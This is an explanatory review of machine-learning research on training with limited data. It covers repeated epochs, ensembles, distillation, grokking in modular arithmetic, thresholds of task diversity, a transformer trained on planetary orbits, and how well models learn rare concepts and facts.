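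Averaging cannot remove errors that all the members make. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analysed a simplified model in which the squared error of an ensemble of K members is

$$\text{error} = S + \frac{M - S}{K}$$

M is the average squared error of one ensemble member, and S is the part of that error that members have in common. Adding members reduces the ensemble's error towards S, which includes error due to their shared dataset. In this theory, long training makes M grow without limit while S stays bounded, so large ensembles can usefully train for longer. Yang and colleagues also trained small language models on 100 million tokens. At equal compute, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width.

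Kim and colleagues got their lowest predicted loss, 3.17, by letting both the number of models in an ensemble and the size of each model grow without limit. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. Stronger weight decay alone accounts for a factor of 2.29. The 5.17 figure comes from fitting a curve to the end points of other curves, so it is less certain than the results from models they trained. Their best trained ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

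The savings stayed about the same when the experiments were repeated with up to 1.6 billion tokens. If they also held for the largest models, a fivefold saving would cover less than two years of growth in training datasets at the earlier rate of 2.4 times a year.

### Distillation and the mathematics experiment

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one member. Distillation reduces the compute needed by training a single small model, the student, to imitate a better one, the teacher. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each to generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the student 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The student retained 83% of the ensemble's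 improvement over the ordinary model.

More surprisingly, a single model could serve as teacher to an identical student. The student reached a loss of about 3.43, the limit they had predicted for an infinitely large model trained in the ordinary way. No new human text entered the process at any stage, so the improvement must have come from making better use of the original tokens. (Training on machine-written text can also harm a model, but mixing in the original text prevented that here.)

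Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on mathematics. They further trained Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on web pages about mathematics, limiting themselves to 4 billion of the dataset's 73 billion tokens. The scores are averages over three tests of mathematical problem solving.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
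| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the comparison favors their method. The 73-billion-token run did not use smaller batches, which alone added almost four points. The winning system also consisted of eight models instead of one. Still, models could learn far more from four billion tokens than they had with the original settings. Stronger weight decay made no difference here.

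### Adding overfitting to the formula

Under the effective-data formula, another epoch always helps at least slightly, but in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, extra epochs eventually did harm. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but they removed most of the runs that overfitted before estimating R*. They reasoned that developers can stop training early, so the formula doesn't need to predict how much worse a model gets after that point. Their estimate of 15.39 is therefore based mostly on runs that did not overfit.

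Lovelace and colleagues count every repeated token as fully fresh and charge for overfitting separately:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{b}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. P measures how readily a training method overfits. They fitted this formula and two more flexible versions to runs with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 epochs. On a heavily filtered web dataset, their formulas explained 95% to 99% of the variation in loss among runs with repeated text, while the effective-data formula explained about 63%. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, which helps explain why such strong weight decay worked for Kim and colleagues. It also raised the loss of models trained for a single epoch, so weight decay this strong helps only when text is scarce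 compared with compute.

The new penalty formula reverses the earlier advice about model size. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the effective-data formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the most flexible version of the penalty formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower perplexity, 17.7 against 19.3. They traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated from another group's runs and that fitted their own single-epoch models poorly.

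Published limits on useful repetition range from about four epochs to dozens. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that much of the disagreement depends on what the experimenters held constant. For every model size, they measured how the loss fell with fresh text and compared the repeated runs with that curve. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The number of epochs at which repeats were worth half as much as fresh text, on average, was about

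$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where D counts all tokens processed, including repeats. This gives five or six epochs at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter (the measured values were four to five) and about ten at 300.

When Chai and Xiong fixed the text at a billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after fewer than four. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs stayed at about four for ordinary web pages. So larger models tolerate less repetition only if they aren't given more text. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text did worse than the single epoch, which the effective-data formula cannot represent.

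Showing each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before starting again, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or roughly 1.3 per token, which is a very large drop in quality. Computer code could also be repeated fewer times than books before quality suffered.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, studied repetition in linear regression, a much simpler method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They proved that each of the first few epochs is worth about as much as the same amount of fresh data, and that the benefit of repetition then levels off at a limit that rises with the size of the dataset. Experiments with language models supported this, so a single constant such as 15.39 cannot hold for datasets of every size. But the limit may rise slowly. In one of the cases they analysed,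 it grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If it were exactly proportional to that logarithm, going from 200 million to 10 trillion tokens would raise it by only 57%.

### Diffusion models and masked text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. When a diffusion language model is trained, a random share of the tokens in a passage is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible ones on both sides. Different tokens are hidden each time, so each repetition of a passage gives the model a slightly different prediction task.

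*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models outperformed autoregressive models on scarce, repeated text once compute passed a certain threshold. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) likewise reported that diffusion models gain more from each distinct token when developers have to repeat text. If the advantage came from predicting tokens in any order, it would be a reason to replace autoregressive models altogether.

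*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the gain, attributing it mainly to the random hiding of tokens. Autoregressive models did as well or better with weight decay and dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the model during training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, after training models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. Much stronger weight decay eliminated this large gap, with losses of 3.48 and 3.42. This doesn't prove that the autoregressive model was better, because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true loss.

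Xu and colleagues then trained an autoregressive model to predict each next token both from the intact passage and from a copy with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this method lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested other ways of altering the text, including prediction from right to left. Replacing random tokens with others was the best single method, and combinations did better still.

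The runs by Xu and colleagues also suggest that a shortage of text raises the loss of large models more than the Chinchilla formula implies. In that formula, the difference in loss between a small dataset and a large one is the same for every model size, but in these runs the difference widened as models grew.

### Smaller batches and the limit of time

A batch is the group of passages processed before each update of a model's parameters. Developers like large batches because many chips can share the work. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that large batches are a poor choice for repeated text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion distinct training tokens, reducing the batch from 512 passages to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of useful epochs from 8 to 20. Small batches make each update noisier, which probably hinders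 memorising.

Min extended useful training to 32 epochs with a few other changes, such as cutting the documents into new passages each epoch. A smaller, 153-million-parameter model kept improving for 240 epochs. Strong weight decay mattered less at the best batch size, where a setting of 0.3 was enough. The thirtyfold increase in weight decay that Kim and colleagues found is therefore specific to their training method.

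The drawback is that training takes a long time, because updates have to happen one after another. A program that makes many small updates cannot finish sooner just because more chips are available. Min extended the fitted curves to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens, which would need about 214 epochs and 340 million updates to come close to its best loss. At roughly two seconds per update, this would take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips, far fewer than the largest developers own. Min presents the example as an illustration, since it lies thousands of times beyond the data tested. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and accept a higher loss.

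### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters and far less text than frontier models train on. The largest model in the 2023 experiments trained on at most 178 billion distinct tokens, about half a percent of the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek V4. But overfitting depends on the ratio of parameters to text as well as absolute size, and by that measure the largest models are at much lower risk than the small ones in these experiments. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion distinct tokens has 0.015 parameters per token, while the largest model that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens had seven. Over four epochs, the 500-billion-parameter model would process 264 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula puts the half-value point at about ten epochs, so four should be well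 within the useful range. Developers who run out of text can probably repeat it several times with little loss in performance.

Larger data savings would require far more compute. The five-model ensemble that cut data needs by a factor of 3.75 used about 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming 16 epochs per member. That is about 11,000 times the compute for training a single Chinchilla-sized model once through the same 200 million tokens. If the same ratio applied to 33 trillion tokens, the ensemble would need nearly 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 7,000 times the largest known training run. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate of five times a year, developers would reach that level in five or six years. Methods that need less compute, such as masking and smaller batches, could bring part of the benefit sooner, but nobody has published a test of them on a frontier model.

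There is less evidence about concepts, because most of these experiments measured only loss. Kim and colleagues ran three tests of everyday physical knowledge and school science, and looked at the scores only after choosing their methods. Their best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. Xu and colleagues report that their model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%. The mathematics experiment is stronger evidence of generalisation because the models had to solve problems, but people had already written at length about the methods needed.

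A model can also lower its loss without forming better concepts. Xu and colleagues found that where masking had helped most, the correct next token was often a common one, such as "and" or a closing bracket. An unusual context, such as a rare name, a mixture of alphabets or messy web code, had made it hard to predict. The model had become better at ignoring distractions, which is useful but doesn't require a new concept.

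Repetition is least likely to help with rare concepts, since it adds no new examples of them. Under the effective-data formula, the repeats in four epochs are worth about 91% as much as fresh text, but that figure is an average over all tokens. Developers could repeat the rare passages more often than the rest, but Chai and Xiong found that concentrating a fixed number of repeats on fewer passages raised the overall loss slightly. Muennighoff and colleagues discuss earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

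Adding a different kind of text may help a model learn such concepts more than repeating the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their English text with Python code and found no drop in the average score on language tasks. Scores on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles written in English, rose sharply once they added any code. The researchers suggest that code teaches a model to track how things change over a long passage, and that this skill carries over to stories about people moving objects between rooms.

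## Small tasks that show when a network finds a general rule

Researchers test whether networks learn general rules by training small ones on artificial tasks, because the contents of a large language model's training data are largely unknown. In an artificial task, they know the rule behind the data, decide how many examples a network gets, and can test it on every case they left out. In two well-studied tasks, networks missed the rule when they had too few examples or too few kinds of examples. In a more recent experiment, a network trained on 20 billion tokens of planetary orbits predicted them almost perfectly but failed a test of whether it had learned the law of gravity.

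### Grokking

Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, moving the hand four hours on from 5 takes it past 0 to 2, so 5 + 4 = 2 (mod 7). The addition table has 49 entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, uses this clock to contrast two ways a network can get every training sum right. It can store each answer separately, or it can learn the single operation of turning the hand, which also gives the answers in the rest of the table.

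In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on parts of such tables. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division mod 97, which is 4,656 equations. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 updates. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 updates, and its accuracy became nearly perfect only after about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

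A million updates amount to more than 100,000 passes over the same equations. In the experiments on web text, a few dozen passes could make a model worse. The network trained on equations also seemed to be overfitting badly, since its loss on unseen equations rose until about 100,000 updates, but the loss fell with further training.

Power and colleagues found that a network needed more training when it had less data from a table of the ways to shuffle five objects. At around 25% to 30% of the table, each 1% cut in the training data added 40% to 50% to the time before the network generalised, so five such cuts would multiply the time by five to eight. Compute can therefore replace some examples, but it takes a lot of compute to replace a few. Weight decay, which also helped language models cope with repeated text, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other training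 methods. For one irregular formula, x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), no network generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a network on 30% of the 12,769 sums mod 113, then examined its parameters to work out what it had learned. The network represented the numbers as points on a circle and added them by rotating around it, like the hand of a clock.

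On the seven-hour clock, each hour is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. Together they make 463 degrees, which is one full turn and 103 degrees, the position of 2. The network scores every possible answer c by how close it is to that position:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here a and b are the numbers to add, p is the number of hours on the clock, and k sets how far the hand turns per hour. With k = 1 it moves a seventh of a turn, and with k = 2 two sevenths. For 5 + 4 the scores are:

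| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding k = 2 increases the lead to 1.6. On a clock with 113 hours, any single value of k gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, so the network needs several. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

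The network's first layer converts a and b into sines and cosines. Later layers combine these using the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines, and the last step compares the result with each possible answer. Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting the five values of k left the network no better than chance, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

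The training data contained no angles, circles, or information about the order of the numbers. The network formed these concepts from examples alone, so a network can learn a concept that isn't written down in its training data.

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished calculation, so they could look for traces of it earlier in training. The network memorised its sums during the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it built the clock calculation, although its loss on training and unseen sums stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply.

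So this small network formed a general rule while the loss was level, which is one of the observations that would count against the claim that concept formation stops when the loss stops falling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still explains grokking in this way. But the measurements work only for this one calculation and took a lot of manual effort, so they can't be used to watch concepts form in a large language model.

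### Critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained why the rule usually wins in the end, and when it loses. With weight decay, training minimises

$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2$$

where L is the loss on the training data, P² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and α is the strength of weight decay. Once a network gets every training sum right, it can still reduce L by becoming more confident, but this takes larger parameters and so increases the other term. Training therefore favours whichever method achieves a given confidence with smaller parameters.

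Memorising needs larger parameters for every extra sum, while the clock rule needs parameters of the same size for a thousand sums as for ten thousand. Memorising therefore needs smaller parameters than the rule only when there are very few sums. The critical dataset size is the number of sums at which both methods need parameters of the same size. Below it, longer training doesn't help, because the network has already found the method that needs smaller parameters. Changing α shouldn't affect the critical size, since it scales the penalty on both methods' parameters in the same proportion.

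Varma and colleagues confirmed that networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger parameters as the number of examples grew, while networks that relied on the clock rule did not.

The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported before, that a network that has learned the rule from the full table would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough part of it. In experiments, accuracy on the other sums fell sharply, in some cases to nearly zero, while the network still got its remaining training sums right. The strength of weight decay barely changed how small that part had to be. With 800 to 1,000 of the 12,769 sums, networks kept an accuracy of about 70%.

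Learning the rule from scratch took more examples than keeping it. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six networks generalised only partially. One of these, trained on around 2,000 sums, got about 70% of unseen sums right. A network that had already learned the rule needed at most half as many sums to keep the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an "oversimplified concept", because the initial parameters and the course of training also matter.

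Their theory depends on weight decay, but the million-update run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that the training procedure also favours small parameters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. They suggest that it can occur wherever a learning method selects solutions by both their complexity and their errors.

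The long delay between memorising and generalising occurs when training data is scarce. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on only 20% of the sums mod 97, because networks given a larger share generalise without memorising first. In the earlier studies that *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reviews, adding data beyond the minimum needed often made networks generalise sooner.

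Larger networks are more likely to memorise before they generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe grokking as a race between the two. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to memorise random answers and to generalise on modular division. Small networks generalised faster than they could memorise, and did so without delay even when they had room to store every answer. Larger networks memorised first because they memorised much faster.

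Song and Ye's networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising half of the division table mod 113, which takes about 43,000 bits, requires about 55,000 parameters. According to their fitted formula, a network with twice the capacity needed would take about 3,100 epochs to memorise that much random data, and one with ten times the capacity needed would take 37. From these measurements, they predicted that on tables above about mod 168, no network would consistently memorise the training data before finding the general rule. None of the network sizes they tested at mod 197 and mod 199 consistently did so.

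Language models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters could store about 0.4 trillion bits, while 33 trillion tokens at a loss of 1.8 contain about 86 trillion. The storage figure comes from tiny networks, so this comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to suggest that training generally favours rules over memorising. The balance may still differ between concepts, because memorising ten examples of a rare one takes almost no capacity. Varma and colleagues expect the same competition in realistic models, though without such sharp transitions, because these models contain many methods between pure memorising and a perfect rule.

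### A threshold in the number of tasks

A network can also have plenty of examples but too few kinds of them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

In their experiment, a task was a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and a result, their weighted sum plus some noise. The model had to predict each result from the examples before it. The researchers drew a set number of tasks before training and reused them throughout, with new random numbers every time. A standard run had 128 million prompts however many tasks there were, so the researchers could change the variety of the data without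 changing its amount.

A model can solve such prompts by recall or by regression. Recall compares the examples with every task from training and averages those tasks, giving far more influence to the ones that fit well. This is the best possible method if all future tasks come from the same set. Regression calculates the weights directly, by choosing the w that minimises

$$\sum_j (y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

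where x and y are the numbers and results in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the experiment. This works for any task.

Suppose there is only one weight, the training tasks had weights of 1 and 3, and the new task has a weight of 2.4. The prompt shows that 1 gives 2.4 and 2 gives 4.8. Recall gives 3.0, the closest training weight. Regression gives 2.3, slightly below the true value because the second term in the formula pulls weights towards zero.

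With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved as if it were recalling them and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it gradually moved towards regression. The effect of additional data reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more prompts from the same tasks pushed the model from regression towards recall, while above it, more prompts made the model better at tasks it had never seen. For a smaller model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

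Above the threshold, the model learned the more general method, even though recalling its training tasks would have given a lower loss on them.

Below the threshold, the smaller model first moved towards regression, then gradually returned to recall with more training. This is the reverse of grokking, where long training on the same data eventually produced the rule. When Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller model four times as long, its threshold stayed the same. More passes over the same data can therefore help or hinder a network in learning a general rule, depending on how many different cases the data contains.

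The threshold rose slowly as tasks became more complicated, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight weights to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the model needed examples of only a tiny fraction of them. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. Larger models had higher thresholds, up to a point.

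These numbers don't carry over to language, because it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them. But if language models behave similarly, another trillion tokens of familiar kinds of web page could help them form new abstractions less than a much smaller amount of unfamiliar material would.

### A model of orbits that missed the law of gravity

A shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation for the failure that Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reported. They were inspired by the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on everything else:

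$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force depends on the two masses and the distance r between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict orbits would progress from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's law of gravitation.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and all following the same law of motion, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens for 25 epochs. The dataset had about 180 distinct tokens per parameter, nine times the Chinchilla ratio. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

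The test for Newton's law measures how the model learns something new. Limited data leaves several answers possible, and a learner's inductive bias is its built-in tendency to prefer some of them. If the model had organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of such quantities, each with 100 examples, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different physical situations and different predictions for similar ones.

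The researchers then trained the model to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When a simple comparison method used the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times. The test was therefore possible to pass, but the comparison method had a large advantage because the transformer had to infer the masses and velocities from a list of positions.

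Vafa and colleagues also tried simpler systems with two bodies of similar mass, and the result was equally nonsensical. In a small test, they gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the predictions were poor, even though such models train on physics texts. This is weak evidence about current systems, because ten unlabelled numbers provide little information and much stronger models have since appeared.

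An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that the models had instead learned only what their training task required. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. This partial knowledge of the board was still useful, since a transformer trained on moves learned to judge which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained one.

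### Changing the design of the model

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had designed the model. One problem was the 7,000 bins. The model starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn which positions are close together. After training, the best straight-line fit between those numbers and the true coordinates explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate map of space, the model could hardly calculate distances or their squares.

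More data would help with this, but inefficiently. In experiments on a simpler task, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation was about

$$0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. At 7,000 bins the gains from more data shrank as the dataset grew, while cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

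Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu's team solved the problem by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from errors. Ordinary coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tested.

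The improved model still preferred Kepler's approach. Using the previous 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, while a simple readout of its internal values recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues then let the model use only the two latest positions. This matches Newton's mechanics, in which, for short time steps,

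$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{previous}} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where r is now the planet's position, a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time step. The readout now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the match for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

This version predicted orbits less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two by prediction error would have kept the ellipse model.

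The result shows that a transformer can represent the force without being given the formula for gravity, but it falls short of rediscovering Newton's law. The simulated planets all circled a sun of the same mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. It also had only two positions to work from, which left little alternative to calculating the acceleration. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the model and did not repeat the test by Vafa and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the new model would apply the law to an unfamiliar task.

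In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question that test itself, arguing that training a model on a new quantity can destroy knowledge it already had. They instead applied a simple readout to the internal values of unchanged models. In orbital and fluid simulations, the readouts recovered physical quantities, including the inverse-square pattern of gravity, with correlations above 0.90. After further training of the kind that Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation could drop to about 0.05. In the orbit experiment, this training had made the model discard speed and distance and rely on masses, which stay constant.

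Vafa and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. A readout can find many quantities in a network, including ones the network never uses. The two methods therefore measure different things, and a model could contain information about the force without being able to use it to learn new tasks. The ability to learn new tasks matters more to anyone who wants new abstractions from AI.

### More data or a better-suited model

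In the arithmetic and regression tasks, more examples or more varied ones were enough for the network to learn the general rule. The orbit model already had many varied examples. It was trained to predict positions accurately, and fitting curves was a good way to do that, so more orbits of the same kind would probably have produced better curves.

Built-in preferences influenced the outcome in all of these experiments. Weight decay, a preference for small parameters, reduced the number of examples needed for arithmetic and the number of tasks needed for regression. A suitable network design can also supply information that the data would otherwise have to provide. The review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) notes that a network can recover the law of gravity when it represents separate bodies and the forces between each pair. It also warns that assumptions imposed too rigidly can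 hide the effect researchers hope to find.

Better design could therefore partly make up for a shortage of text, but developers have to know which preferences to build in. Liu and colleagues limited their model to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. To find an undiscovered law, developers would have to try many designs and choose among them by something other than prediction error, which in this case was lower for the ellipses.

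## Rare concepts in web-scale training data

In the toy tasks, researchers chose how many examples each network got, but on the web some concepts appear in millions of documents and others in only a handful. Models do much worse on the rare concepts, and adding more data of the same kind improves their performance only slowly. A theory of how networks learn skills offers an explanation and a formula for how many skills a network can learn from a fixed amount of text.

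### Counting concepts in captioned images

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, made one of the most thorough counts of concepts in training data. They studied ten versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and 24 models that generate images from descriptions. The five public training datasets each contained between 3 million and 400 million captioned images. CLIP had a reputation for recognising things absent from its training data, and the researchers wanted to know whether those things were really absent.

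The study used 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. Most were objects, such as a goldfish, but some were scenes or actions, such as brushing teeth. To count how often each concept appeared, the researchers searched the captions for its name, ran an image-tagging program over the pictures, and counted only the examples that both methods found. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because in 5% to 36% of examples, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

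Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of something adds a certain number of points, gaining the same number of points again takes 10,000 pictures, and the next equal gain takes 100,000. The same pattern appeared when models classified images, matched them with captions or generated new ones.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contains more near-copies of their test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million. CLIP's scores fell, but it still did better on common concepts. So did models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

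More than two thirds of the concepts hardly ever appeared in the datasets, and concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others. Another web dataset would therefore mostly add examples of what is already common. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The gap was narrowing among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

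### Facts found in few documents

Language models show a similar pattern with facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted documents naming both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

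The counts of relevant documents are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a sample contained relevant information. But rare facts weren't simply harder, because people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents probably caused the difference.

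At ten points per tenfold increase in documents about a fact, doubling all the text would add about three points. Adding documents about rare facts is far more efficient. A fact with ten documents needs 90 more to gain ten points, while a fact with 10,000 needs 90,000 more. This works only if those documents exist or someone is willing to write them.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts. This now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also correctly answer differently worded questions about it, asked in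 both directions.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Better recall can therefore fill some apparent gaps in training data. The test covered only Wikipedia, though, and even its least visited pages are better known than much of the web.

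Larger models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the model fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Training datasets have also grown since BLOOM, from hundreds of billions of tokens to tens of trillions, so a fact that once appeared in ten documents may now appear in hundreds.

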